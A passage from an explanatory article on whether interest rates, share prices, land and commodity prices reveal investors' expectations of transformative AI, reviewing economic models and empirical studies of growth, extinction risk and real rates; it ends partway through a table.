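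It also requires price statistics to leave out the improvement. If statisticians fully adjusted for quality, they would record the better goods as a fall in prices. The payments on an inflation-linked bond would fall with the price index, and the Ramsey rule would again apply to its real yield, with the improvement counted as growth. In practice, it is hard to adjust for quality, and harder to compare periods in which people could buy different things.

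One commenter discussing the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thought that new goods had significantly slowed but not reversed the historical decline in the value of extra consumption. The commenter expected most investors who anticipated an AI boom to expect the same for themselves. On this view, low rates are still evidence that investors do not expect artificial general intelligence soon, but weaker evidence than the original argument implied. The commenter agreed with another participant that longer lives could be an exception, depending on what the extra years cost.

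A higher risk of extinction still makes people less willing to save, which raises interest rates, because they may not live to enjoy new goods or higher status. If these objections are right, long-term yields would reflect fears of extinction but not hopes of abundance.

Chow and colleagues note that interest rates would not respond to either prospect if everyone in the economy were too short-sighted to see it coming. If consumers were short-sighted but financial traders were not, the prospect would still affect bond prices.

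### Workers who can only buy safe bonds

The precautionary argument is more plausible in models where households differ. The economy as a whole is unlikely to shrink by 20% because of AI, but a worker who loses a job to AI could easily lose that much income or more.

Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* describes an economy in which AI automates most human labour. Under the baseline settings, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the average return on shares minus the return on safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%.

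The effect on interest rates depends on who can buy which assets. Some people live on their wages and have no access to risky investments such as shares. When they expect AI to take over their work, they save more, and they can put the money only in safe assets. Maresca, quoted in The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*, calls this saving "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". The extra demand raises the price of safe assets and lowers their yield.

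Growth in the rest of the economy does not prevent this because, under the Ramsey rule, the interest rate a worker will accept on a bond depends on the expected growth of the worker's own consumption. With log utility and an impatience of 1% a year, a worker who expects consumption to fall by 1% a year will accept an interest rate of zero. If the same worker expected consumption to grow with the economy at 11% a year, the rate would have to be 12%.

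If shares return 20 percentage points more than safe bonds, shareholders can expect a large profit from borrowing at the safe rate to buy more shares. Borrowing on a large scale would push the safe rate back up, so the gap can last only if shareholders consider this too risky or cannot borrow enough. An equity premium of over 20% is more than three times the model's starting value, so either the risk or the limit on borrowing would have to be severe.

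A year earlier, Maresca had found that a race to own wealth before AI arrives could push interest rates up sharply. In both models, people save more because they fear for their wages, but the models differ in which assets people can buy. In the 2025 model, every household can buy capital, so households lend only at a high rate. In the 2026 model, workers cannot buy risky capital, so they compete for safe assets and drive the rate down.

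According to The Breakdown, Maresca regards the two results as theoretical extremes. Reality probably lies between them, since many workers own some shares through retirement funds but would still lose far more in wages than they gained in dividends. Between the extremes, whether rates rise or fall depends on how easily ordinary savers can buy a stake in AI.

Maresca also finds that the effect on yields is negative but small at all maturities, even if firms adopt AI very quickly. If that is right, bond yields might be much the same whether investors fully expected AI to automate most labour or expected nothing unusual.

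Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that some people in San Francisco talk about saving less because they expect to be rich or dead. His colleague Anton Korinek, an economist who works on AI, has spoken publicly about putting less into his children's college savings. Other people, Halperin said, want to save more because they are worried about the future. He accepts that this extra saving would lower interest rates, and he ranks this objection among the strongest too.

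Halperin replies that faster growth has not historically come with so much extra personal risk that rates fell, although AI could be different. Wealthier people also have more influence on asset prices. In his example, most people fear unemployment for five years, and then for the next five a small group of owners holds nearly all the wealth and rapidly increases its consumption. If fear keeps the rate at zero in the first period and the owners' growing consumption raises it to 10% in the second, today's ten-year yield is still 5%.

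Halperin also doubts that most people would end up worse off. After a decade of 30% annual growth, about 7% of output would equal everything the economy produces today, so even a little redistribution would leave people better off than they are now. At the 11% annual growth in Maresca's model, matching today's output would take about 35% of output after ten years, which would be much harder politically. Halperin himself notes that American workers received limited help when trade with China cost them their jobs. Workers who expect little help have reason to save now, even if a generous policy eventually arrives.

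### Saving by the owners of AI

Halperin's reply assumes that the new owners of wealth spend a good part of it. If they save nearly all of it, their own saving pushes interest rates down. Caballero (2026) models this possibility in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*. Workers in his model own nothing and spend their wages, so only the owners of capital, whom he calls capitalists, save.

Capitalists enjoy being wealthy as well as consuming. Their utility at each moment is log *c* + θ*W*, where *c* is their consumption, *W* is their wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. This changes their Euler equation, so that the real interest rate is

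*r* = ρ + growth of *c* − θ*c*

The first two terms are the Ramsey rule with log utility. The last is new and lowers the rate, because people who enjoy wealth will hold it for a smaller return. Once the economy has settled down and consumption no longer grows, the rate is

*r* = ρ / (1 + θ*W*)

If ρ is 4%, the interest rate is 4% when θ is zero, 2% when θ*W* is 1, and 1% when θ*W* is 3. The rate is lower when capitalists are richer. Caballero relates this to evidence that richer households spend a smaller share of what they have.

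In Caballero's model, AI makes capitalists richer because they own it and receive the income from the work it takes over. Normally each additional unit of capital earns less than the one before, which discourages further investment. AI suspends this decline for a while because new AI labour keeps new conventional capital fully in use. The decline resumes when AI reaches limits such as the supply of data or electricity.

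These forces can give the economy two stable steady states. In one, capital is scarce and firms use little AI. In the other, capital is abundant, capitalists are rich, and the resulting low interest rate makes it worthwhile to maintain that much capital. An economy below a threshold between the two drifts back to the low-capital state, while one above it can continue to the high-capital state.

Caballero argues that the economy can move from the low point to the high one only if investors are temporarily over-optimistic. If they wrongly believe that AI capital will earn an extra return *x*, they bid up the price of capital, firms build more of it, and capitalists cut their consumption to pay for it. According to Caballero's abstract, this raises the real interest rate during the boom.

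Investors slowly learn from disappointing returns, and the imagined extra return shrinks according to

*x* at time *t* = *x* at the start / (1 + *ht*)

where *h* measures how quickly they begin to learn. If they start out expecting an extra 4% a year and *h* is 0.25, they still expect an extra 2% after four years and 1% after twelve. If the economy passes the threshold before their optimism becomes too weak to sustain the boom, prices fall but the data centres remain, and the economy continues to the high point. If their optimism fades too soon, the economy returns to where it began.

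If interest rates rise during an AI boom and fall below their usual level afterwards, yields on shorter and longer bonds can move in opposite directions. Suppose the usual rate is 4%, and investors come to expect 6% during a ten-year boom and 2% afterwards. The ten-year yield rises to 6%, but the 30-year yield falls to about 3.3%, the average rate expected over the 30 years. Caballero suggests this may help explain why long-term yields have fallen around AI model releases, if investors took the releases as news that the AI economy would be larger.

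In the model, interest rates rise during the boom, when capital is accumulating quickly, as Chow and colleagues would predict. Growth has stopped at both resting points, so the growth term in the interest rate formula is zero there. The model therefore does not show that rates would be low during explosive growth. Long-term yields would be lower only if investors expected the fast growth to end well before the bonds matured.

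Caballero has also not fitted the model to data, so his figures illustrate what could happen but don't estimate how far rates would rise or fall. The size of the final decline depends on θ, and without it both the lower long-run rate and the second resting point disappear. The decline also depends on governments leaving the gains with capitalists, because a tax that gave them to workers would move income from people who save to people who spend. In Caballero's high-capital economy, workers earn higher wages than before, although their share of total income is smaller. Maresca's workers, by contrast, save because they expect to lose out. The two models predict lower rates for almost opposite reasons, and surveys of who is saving more could help to distinguish between them.

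### Government bonds as a bet on growth

US Treasury bonds carry a risk that the argument so far has ignored. They pay in dollars, and the government may struggle to meet its obligations in full without inflation. Investors who worry about this demand a higher yield. If AI improved the government's finances, that extra yield could shrink enough to lower Treasury yields even if the truly safe interest rate rose.

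Kung, Lustig and Paron set out this argument in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (April 2026). They describe government debt as a claim on future primary surpluses, meaning tax revenue minus all spending except interest. Faster economic growth raises revenue slightly more than proportionally, because higher real incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending rises much less. The cost of Medicare, which provides health insurance for older people, depends mainly on how many people turn 65. A retiree's first Social Security payment depends on wages, but later payments rise only with inflation. Most of the extra revenue therefore reduces the deficit.

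Kung and colleagues calculate from official budget projections that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add 1.3 trillion dollars to the underlying value of US government debt, which has a market value of about 32 trillion. An extra half a point would add 6.5 trillion and hold debt to about 124% of GDP in 2055, compared with 172% in the official projection. These are modest amounts of growth. KfW (2026), the German state development bank, lists estimates of AI's contribution to annual US growth, including 0.1 points from the Congressional Budget Office and 0.3 from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

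In line with the Ramsey rule, Kung and colleagues let the real interest rate rise about one-for-one with productivity growth in the long run, which cancels roughly half of the benefit of faster growth. The extra 0.1 points of growth are worth 1.3 trillion dollars, but would be worth 2.5 trillion if interest rates stayed fixed. They add that uncertainty about AI could also make Treasuries more valuable, because faster growth adds more to the debt's value than an equal slowdown removes.

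Kung and colleagues' estimate of the effect on yields is less reliable. In one place they say that 0.1 points of extra growth would lower nominal Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced it in, and in another they say 101. Their valuation of the debt also depends entirely on surpluses after 2055, because official projections show the government running deficits for the next 30 years, with a present value of 12.5 trillion dollars. Kung and colleagues choose the size of those surpluses to match the debt's market value today, without saying what would produce them.

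The argument requires investors to treat Treasuries as risky debt. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, contends that they already do. He says that the premium investors pay for the safety of Treasuries has eroded and that Treasuries sell off on bad fiscal news, while the Federal Reserve and financial regulators still treat them as safe.

Gomez Cram, Kung and Lustig (2025), in *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?*, offer evidence for this from official cost estimates of proposed laws. They find that a one-time deficit increase of 1% of GDP raises the ten-year nominal yield by 0.75 basis points, and a persistent increase raises it by 6.75 basis points. Investors expected future surpluses to cover less than half of the new deficits.

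Yields therefore respond to the budget in the direction the argument requires, but only slightly. At 6.75 basis points for each 1% of GDP, a fall of 70 basis points would take a persistent budget improvement of about 10% of GDP, which is more than the current federal deficit. An extra 0.1 points of growth a year makes the economy only about 1% larger after a decade. Either the long-run benefit is smaller than Kung and colleagues calculate, or investors respond to far less than the full amount.

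There are also reasons to doubt that AI would help the budget so much. Kung and colleagues themselves warn that Congress might give the money away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. AI could also shift income from wages to profits, which the US taxes less heavily. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports a Yale team's estimate that if AI raised annual growth to 3.3% while labour's share of income fell, federal revenue would be 216 billion dollars higher in 2030, about a tenth of that year's projected deficit.

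*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, lists other costs. Longer lives could raise spending on the old, workers who lose their jobs could need support, and an arms race in AI could increase defence spending. The higher interest rates that Chow and colleagues predict would also make the government's debt more expensive. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reports that economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve think more than half of a possible $2.2 trillion saving by 2036 could be lost.

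Still, the budget could improve a good deal even if workers fared badly. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) models scenarios that combine faster productivity growth with job losses, greater inequality and a larger share of income for capital. According to Columbia Gorge News, the most severe scenario, with permanent job losses and income shifting almost entirely to the owners of capital, leaves federal debt at about 126% of GDP in 2056, compared with 175% in the official projection.

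If the budget argument is correct, Treasury yields could fall while expectations of growth rise, and economists would need other evidence, such as the price of insurance against a US default, to separate the two effects. But better public finances can lower yields only by removing the compensation for fiscal risk that yields already contain. If that compensation is one percentage point, one extra point of expected growth would cancel the whole reduction under log utility. The argument could explain why yields fall when investors expect AI to be moderately useful, but growth of 30% a year would raise the safe rate by far more than a better budget could lower it.

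## What transformative AI would do to share, land and commodity prices in theory

Share prices depend on expected profits as well as discount rates, so AI can push them up and down at the same time. Chow and colleagues find it unclear whether transformative AI would raise or lower share prices, whereas in most models it would raise interest rates. They acknowledge that it is tempting to infer expectations of transformative AI from the market values of Alphabet, Nvidia or the chipmaker TSMC, but this uncertainty makes those values harder to interpret.

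### Profits against discount rates

Suppose that companies together pay a dividend of *D* this year, and that dividends and consumption both grow at a rate *g* forever. The dividend *t* years from now will be *D* × e^(*gt*). At a real interest rate of *r*, it is worth *D* × e^(*gt*) × e^(−*rt*) today. Adding up all future dividends gives

price = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

as long as *r* is larger than *g*. Under the Ramsey rule, *r* is ρ + *g*/σ. Substituting this and dividing by *D* gives the price-dividend ratio:

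price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + (1/σ − 1) × *g*)

Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also makes investors discount them more heavily. If the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (σ) is below 1, the heavier discounting outweighs the larger dividends and the price-dividend ratio falls. If σ is above 1, the ratio rises. News about future growth does not change this year's dividend, so share prices rise or fall in proportion to the ratio.

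The table shows the ratio for an impatience of 2% a year. The last column is for a growth explosion that starts now, lasts ten years and is followed by ordinary growth.

| Elasticity σ | 2% growth forever | 4% growth forever | 30% growth for ten years, then 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 150 | 182 |

The same growth explosion could therefore wipe out most of the stock market's value or more than double it. With log utility (σ = 1), share prices would not react. At σ = 1.5, the formula gives an infinite ratio once permanent growth reaches 6%, so shares can have a finite price only if the explosion ends.

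Economists disagree about which row is right. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists often set σ below 1, while finance papers typically set it above 1. They cite a study of mortgage borrowers that estimated it at 0.1. One sentence in their November 2023 draft mistakenly associates lower share prices with an elasticity above 1, but the draft correctly says elsewhere that an elasticity of 0.1 implies a sharp fall in share prices on news of faster growth.

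The formula leaves out the equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding risky shares, which AI could also change. The premium rises by about three percentage points in Wachter and Wachter's model and by much more in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, so shareholders would discount profits more heavily even if the safe interest rate rose little or fell. But if saving by the owners of AI eventually lowers interest rates, as in Caballero's model, discounting may not cancel out the effect of larger profits on share prices.

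### Extinction and lost profits

Shares and bonds would both be worthless after human extinction. Fear of extinction and hope of rapid growth both raise bond yields, but they can move share prices in opposite directions.

An annual extinction risk of *m* adds to impatience, so the price-dividend ratio becomes 1 / (ρ + *m* + (1/σ − 1) × *g*). If σ = 1.5 and investors raise their growth forecast from 2% to 4%, that change alone would double share prices from 75 to 150 times dividends. If they also come to expect an extinction risk of 0.67% a year, the ratio returns to 75. Share prices would then be unchanged, although the real interest rate would have risen from 3.3% to 5.3%.

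Chow and colleagues point out that disasters people survive typically hurt shares more than safe bonds, which is why some economists use them to explain the equity premium. The risk of extinction cannot explain it, because holders of both assets would lose everything.

Even if AI goes well, shareholders might not receive the profits. In 2023, OpenAI had a cap on the profits its investors could earn, and researchers had proposed a "Windfall Clause" under which AI companies would promise to donate profits above some threshold. Chow and colleagues also think a government might nationalize, or try to nationalize, a company that developed transformative AI.

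Competition could have the same effect without any policy. If every firm can use AI to produce something cheaply, its price falls and customers receive most of the benefit. Fortune (2026) reported a similar idea from a researcher on a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, who suggested that AI may be producing gains that don't appear in the statistics because it destroys the value of what it makes abundant.

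The profits might also go to companies whose shares the public cannot buy. OpenAI did not trade on a stock exchange when Chow and colleagues wrote, and they compare the situation to investing in car companies at the start of the twentieth century. Some of the eventual winners may not exist yet. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) models an economy in which innovation reduces existing firms' profits and makes older workers' skills less valuable. *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) adds that even shareholders in innovative firms miss part of the gains, because innovators keep some of them and cannot sell claims on ideas they have not had yet.

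A small amount of displacement can matter more than a large change in growth. Suppose new firms take enough business that the dividends of today's firms grow one percentage point a year more slowly than the economy. At σ = 1.5 and 4% growth, the ratio is then 60 instead of 150, which is lower than the 75 it would be with 2% growth and no new firms. A stock market index could therefore fall on news that the economy will grow twice as fast.

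### Why AI would favour some firms over others

AI could also change firms' relative values by affecting their labour costs, the demand for their products and the competition they face.

Researchers often start with labour exposure, the share of a firm's work that generative AI could do or speed up. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) describes two ways exposure could raise profits. AI might replace workers at a lower cost or make them more productive.

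A firm with sales of 100, wages of 50 and other costs of 40 makes a profit of 10. If AI does for 4 the work that used to cost 10 in wages, profit rises to 16. The firm could instead keep all its workers and use AI to help them produce 10% more. If its other costs rise in proportion, to 44, then sales are 110, total costs are 94 and profit is again 16. But the firm then has to find buyers for the extra output, and its workers may ask for a share of the gain.

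*The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values*, a 2024 version of work by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, distinguishes jobs by whether AI can do their core tasks or only supplemental ones. If AI can do the core tasks, as with proofreaders or web developers, a firm may no longer need the worker. If it can do only supplemental tasks, as with financial managers or pharmacy aides, the worker has more time for the core of the job.

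Either way, the gain lasts only if competitors do not take it away. Suppose the firm that cut its wage bill has rivals that can do the same, and competition forces it to lower its prices by 6%. If it sells the same quantity as before, its profit goes back to 10. If a new company built around AI instead forces prices down by 10%, and the quantity is again unchanged, profit falls to 6, even though the firm adopted AI successfully. High labour exposure would then be a sign of risk to the firm, because newcomers can do the exposed work without a large staff.

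Eisfeldt and colleagues give this as a possible reason why the most exposed firms in real estate and leasing lost value relative to the least exposed ones after ChatGPT's release. They also argue that data can protect established firms, because a company's records of its own customers and operations make generative AI more useful to it and are hard for a newcomer to obtain.

Product exposure can also help or hurt a company. Nvidia's market value more than doubled in early 2023 because AI developers needed its chips. A company that sells documents or software may lose sales if customers can use AI to make their own. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, cite a finding by Green, Li and Papanikolaou that firms whose products are easier to deliver digitally underperformed around the launch of Cowork Plugins, an AI product. A software company can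 have high labour and product exposure, saving on programmers while losing customers, so a study that measures only labour exposure may misjudge how AI affects it.

Comparing firms' share prices, rather than looking at the whole market, removes much of the effect of a change in the discount rate, because the change affects all shares. Some of the effect remains if the firms' profits arrive at different times, because distant profits, like long-term bonds, lose more value when the discount rate rises. Shares in AI companies that expect most of their profits in the distant future could therefore do worse than other shares on news that is good for AI, if the news also raises the discount rate.

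Comparing more exposed firms with less exposed ones also removes most of the information about economic growth. The most exposed firms gained almost 5% relative to the least exposed ones in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, but investors could have traded this way whether they expected explosive economic growth or just cheaper office work.

### AI shares as insurance

Investors who expect AI to take away much of their income might pay a high price for AI shares as partial insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this behavior. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write almost all of the paper from a short outline, and he lists several of its flaws in a preface he wrote himself.

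In Chen's model, a representative household sets the prices of listed shares. Each year there is a small probability of a "singularity", in which total consumption jumps by 50% but the fraction going to the household halves. The household's consumption therefore falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its previous level. The rest of total consumption goes to the owners of private AI capital, such as founders and early investors, whose stakes the household cannot buy.

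The household can buy listed AI shares, which initially pay 15% of all dividends. A singularity raises total dividends by 50% and the AI shares' portion to 32%, so dividends on AI shares become 3.2 times as large and those on other shares 1.2 times as large.

The household is also poorer at that point, so it values extra money more. Chen sets risk aversion to 4, so a 25% fall in consumption makes an extra unit of consumption worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much. The AI dividend is therefore worth about ten times as much to the household as before, and the dividend on other shares about four times as much.

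The table shows the resulting price-dividend ratios. The last column gives the ratio for AI shares divided by the ratio for other shares when one in five singularities causes extinction.

| Annual probability of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI relative to other shares | The same, with extinction in 20% of singularities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
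| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% annual probability is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends. Extinction risk narrows the gap because AI shares provide no insurance if nobody survives.

Nearly all of this premium comes from the household's fear of losing income. If the household kept its share of consumption in a singularity, the same calculation with a 1% probability would give ratios of about 9.1 for AI shares and 8.8 for others. Both are below the 9.5 at which all shares would trade if a singularity were impossible. With a risk aversion of 4, σ is 0.25, so faster growth without displacement lowers share prices, as in the earlier formula.

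The argument therefore depends on who sets share prices. If wealthy investors with large stakes in AI have the most influence on prices, the extra dividends would arrive when those investors need money least, so they would have no reason to pay a premium for AI shares as insurance.

A credible government promise to share the gains from AI would also make AI shares cheaper, because households would have less need for them as insurance. Chen considers a more extreme singularity in which output grows tenfold but the household's consumption halves. The household then wants insurance so much that AI shares have no finite price. If the government transfers 30% of the AI owners' consumption to the household and wastes about a quarter of the money in the process, the household ends up with 3.5 times its original consumption and no longer needs insurance.

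Chen compares the model with the Nasdaq index, which has many technology companies and has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Chen concedes that this is weak support, because part of the difference comes from higher earnings and the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies. With a 1% annual probability of a singularity, the model's settings also imply a safe real interest rate of about 10%, far above actual rates, so the size of the premium is only an illustration. Chen also warns that a proposition about investors wanting to block AI development is incorrect as written, because it should have excluded extinction risk.

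Because AI shares would insure investors against a singularity, they should also return less than other shares in years without one. Chen's settings imply returns of about 5.8% on AI shares and 9.7% on others in such a year, if the probability of a singularity stays at 1%. Actual returns have gone the other way. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each firm's share price moved with growth in the use of AI models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the firms whose shares moved most closely with it outperformed those at the other end by about 0.6% a week.

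That does not rule out the insurance motive, because the price of the insurance may have been rising. In Chen's model, AI shares would gain about 70% and other shares about 20% if investors raised the probability they assign to a singularity from 0.5% to 1%. Borri and colleagues think their result could reflect changing expectations about which firms AI will help or harm. They also note that, in theory, the reward for bearing technology risk can be positive or negative. Researchers would need data from a longer period, in which expectations about AI changed little, to tell whether investors accept lower returns on AI shares.

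### Land and commodities

If AI can replace workers but not land or raw materials, these could become extremely valuable. With abundant AI labour, firms could produce much more with each additional hectare or tonne of copper, so they would bid up its price. Chow and colleagues regard the assumption that AI can't replace land or raw materials as highly uncertain. AI might find ways to grow food on less land, for example, or to replace copper with a cheaper material.

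Discounting affects these assets too. If rents grow at the same rate as the economy, the price of land relative to its rent follows the same formula as the price-dividend ratio. With an impatience of 2% and σ = 0.5, raising growth from 2% to 4% lowers the price of land from 25 to 17 times its annual rent. Rents would have to grow by 6% a year for the price to stay at 25 times rent. They could grow that fast for a while if land became the main constraint on production, but not forever, because rent would eventually exceed the economy's entire output.

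A stored commodity pays no rent, so its owner gains only if its price rises. Suppose the owner of some copper expects its real price to triple in 20 years. At a real interest rate of 2%, that future sale is worth about twice today's price. At 6%, it is worth only 0.9 times today's price, so the owner would do better to sell now. Extinction would make land, commodities and shares worthless, so their prices could stay flat even as investors became both more hopeful about AI and more afraid of extinction.

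## Whether real interest rates have followed growth and mortality expectations in the past

Economists disagree about whether past data support the prediction that faster expected growth raises real interest rates. Chow and colleagues find that long-term real rates rise with expected growth, while several studies of longer periods find a weak link or none. There is much less evidence on extinction risk, and it comes mainly from studies of how people save when they expect to live longer or fear a nuclear war.

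### Measuring the real rate

Most historical studies start with nominal interest rates and estimate expected inflation from recent inflation. Chow and colleagues object that this method is inaccurate when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023, US consumer prices were 3.7% higher than a year earlier, and a simple backward-looking model would have projected the same rise for the year ahead. Professional forecasters expected 2.7%. If a one-year bond yielded 5%, its real rate would be 1.3% using the model's projection and 2.3% using the professional forecast.

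Chow and colleagues instead use inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries, with British data going back to 1985. For a wider group of countries, they take ten-year nominal yields and subtract the inflation that professional forecasters expect over the same ten years. These forecasts come from the survey firm Consensus Economics, which covers 89 countries and also collects forecasts of GDP and consumption growth.

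Inflation-linked yields are also an imperfect measure of real interest rates. According to *International Yield Comovements*, the first TIPS yielded over 1% a year extra because they were hard to sell, and this premium had shrunk considerably by around 2004. Part of the early fall in TIPS yields therefore came from the shrinking premium rather than a fall in the real interest rate.

Many governments in the sample might also default, so their yields include compensation for that risk. Chow and colleagues estimate the risk from credit default swaps, which insure against default, and assume that bondholders would recover 60% of their money. If the insurance costs 1% a year, the implied probability of default is about 2.5% a year, because bondholders would lose only 40% of the bond's value in a default. They subtract this probability from the yield, although the expected loss is only about 1%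 a year.

The correction therefore looks too large for risky countries. It could exaggerate the link with growth, because good economic news tends to both raise growth forecasts and make default less likely. But Chow and colleagues also subtracted only the cost of the insurance, and the link remained positive and statistically significant.

### The link with expected growth

The table gives the slopes from the 2023 draft. Each slope is how many percentage points higher the real rate is when expected growth is one point higher. Under the Ramsey rule, the slope should equal 1/σ.

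| What the regression compares | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Nominal yields less forecast inflation, GDP growth | Nominal yields less forecast inflation, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between consecutive surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
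| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Every slope is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates from changes more than those from levels, because comparing a country with itself at another date removes any lasting error in measuring its real rate. The slopes for changes average 0.53, which implies an elasticity of about 1.9, near the top of the range that economists usually consider. The true elasticity could be lower, since errors in the growth forecasts would pull the slopes towards zero and so raise the implied elasticity.

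Expected growth explains little of the variation in interest rates. It accounts for between 1% and 10% of the variation in rate changes, and about a quarter of the variation in the level of inflation-linked yields. In the wider sample, it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in levels. That sample has around 2,000 observations, but they are not fully independent, because growth forecasts fall in many countries at once during a global recession.

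Economists also have trouble explaining large recent movements in rates. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, a survey-based estimate of the US natural rate fell by just over two percentage points before the pandemic and then rose by about one point between 2020 and 2025. They call the rise a puzzle because budget news, AI news and monetary policy news each explain little of it.

Chow and colleagues also find that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster GDP growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. This suggests that investors could predict growth to some extent. But the data for the four countries contain only about ten separate decades in total, and these are not independent because the four economies tend to speed up and slow down together. Populations were also ageing over the period, which could have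 lowered both growth and interest rates.

None of these comparisons shows that expected growth causes higher rates. Chow and colleagues planned to test this using news about patents. A valuable new patent can raise growth forecasts for reasons unrelated to central bank policy or the age of the population. If real rates rise after such news, growth expectations are therefore the likely cause. The 2023 draft lists this test as in progress.

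They nevertheless wrote in that draft's abstract that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates. They repeated the claim in a December 2024 abstract, which a blog reposted as *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025). In their review of the June 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi describe its findings as positive correlations between real rates and both expected and realized growth, and mention no causal test.

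### Longer historical records

After the 2008 financial crisis, US real interest rates stayed negative even once unemployment had returned to normal. The Cleveland Fed's *Productivity Growth and Real Interest Rates in the Long Run* describes slow productivity growth as a popular explanation. Lunsford and West (2019), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, did not find the positive correlation between productivity and real rates that this explanation requires.

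Lunsford and West examined more than 30 possible influences on US real rates, using annual data that mostly run from 1890 to 2016. Rates were higher when the hours worked by the labour force were growing faster. They were lower when more of the population was between 40 and 64, the ages at which people tend to save most.

GDP growth is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in output per hour. If interest rates have followed only the growth in hours worked, a link between rates and GDP growth would reveal little about AI, which would mainly raise output per hour. This objection is strongest against Chow and colleagues' results in levels. Population growth is unlikely to explain why rates also move with revisions to growth forecasts, because forecasters rarely learn much about a country's future workforce between one survey and the next.

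Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2022), in *A Long-Term View of Real Interest Rates*, studied 19 countries since 1870. They found some of the relationships that theory predicts, particularly in the last 30 years, but these did not hold over the full period. Interest rates in financially dominant countries did help explain rates elsewhere. An earlier version, *Why so low for so long?* (2017), lists output and productivity growth, demographics, inequality and risk among the factors tested.

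Andrews and Farboodi note that the studies finding a weak or negative link use shorter-term interest rates, other measures of inflation, or both. In a 2016 paper, for example, James Hamilton and co-authors used central bank rates and yields on short-term government debt, and estimated expected inflation with a statistical model. A ten-year yield depends less on central banks' short-run efforts to steer the economy, and it covers the same period as a ten-year growth forecast.

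This explains only part of the disagreement. Averaging short-term rates over many years can remove most of the business cycle, and the Cleveland Fed study used rolling averages for this purpose. Random errors in measuring expected inflation make the estimated slope between real rates and growth less precise, but they don't push it in either direction. To turn a positive link into a negative one, the errors would have to make researchers underestimate real rates mainly when expected growth was high.

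The choice of period probably matters as much as the choice of bond. Chow and colleagues' data come almost entirely from the decades in which Borio and colleagues also found some support for the theory. Older data include periods when governments controlled interest rates directly. From 1942 to 1951, the Federal Reserve capped Treasury yields, so they could not rise above the cap even if investors expected faster growth. Recent data are more relevant to how investors would respond to AI today, but growth and interest rates both fell gradually during that period, possibly for separate reasons.

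One such reason could be the fading memory of inflation. According to *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, people who have lived through high inflation keep expecting it long afterward, and central banks have to hold real rates high for years to lower those expectations. Real rates would then have fallen as memories of the 1970s faded, even if nobody's growth forecast had changed.

Central banks may also influence what investors believe about the distant future. Christensen and Rudebusch discuss Sebastian Hillenbrand's finding that essentially all of the decline in long-term US rates before the pandemic occurred in three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings. The finding does not show that monetary policy caused the decline, because investors may have treated the Fed's guidance as information about the economy, including its growth. The pattern has not held since 2020.

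In *Longrun Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing avoid the problem with short-term rates by following long-term rates over seven centuries. They find a persistent downward trend since the Renaissance. The only turning points they single out are the Black Death and a wave of government defaults in 1557, not the industrial revolution, which is the usual benchmark for transformative AI.

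Chow and colleagues argue that long-run estimates like these partly reflect a gradual decline in default risk. In earlier estimates by Schmelzing, real rates rose sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders had good reason to doubt governments would repay them. The industrial revolution was also slow compared with the AI scenario. Growth per person in the leading economies took generations to rise from close to zero to between 1% and 2% a year. At a slope of 0.53, this would have added at most about one percentage point to real rates, which a decline in default risk could easily have hidden.

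### Extrapolating to 30% growth

Transformative AI would increase growth by far more than any increase in the modern data. To avoid outliers, Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which a country's GDP growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though they report that the slopes remain positive and mostly significant when those cases are included. An increase in growth from 1% to 30% would be 58 times that limit.

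The next table shows what their lowest, average and highest slopes would imply if the relationship remained a straight line and investors were certain of the faster growth. The average is for changes only.

| Slope | Rise in the real rate if growth increases by 2 points | Rise if growth increases by 29 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.4 points | 5.5 points |
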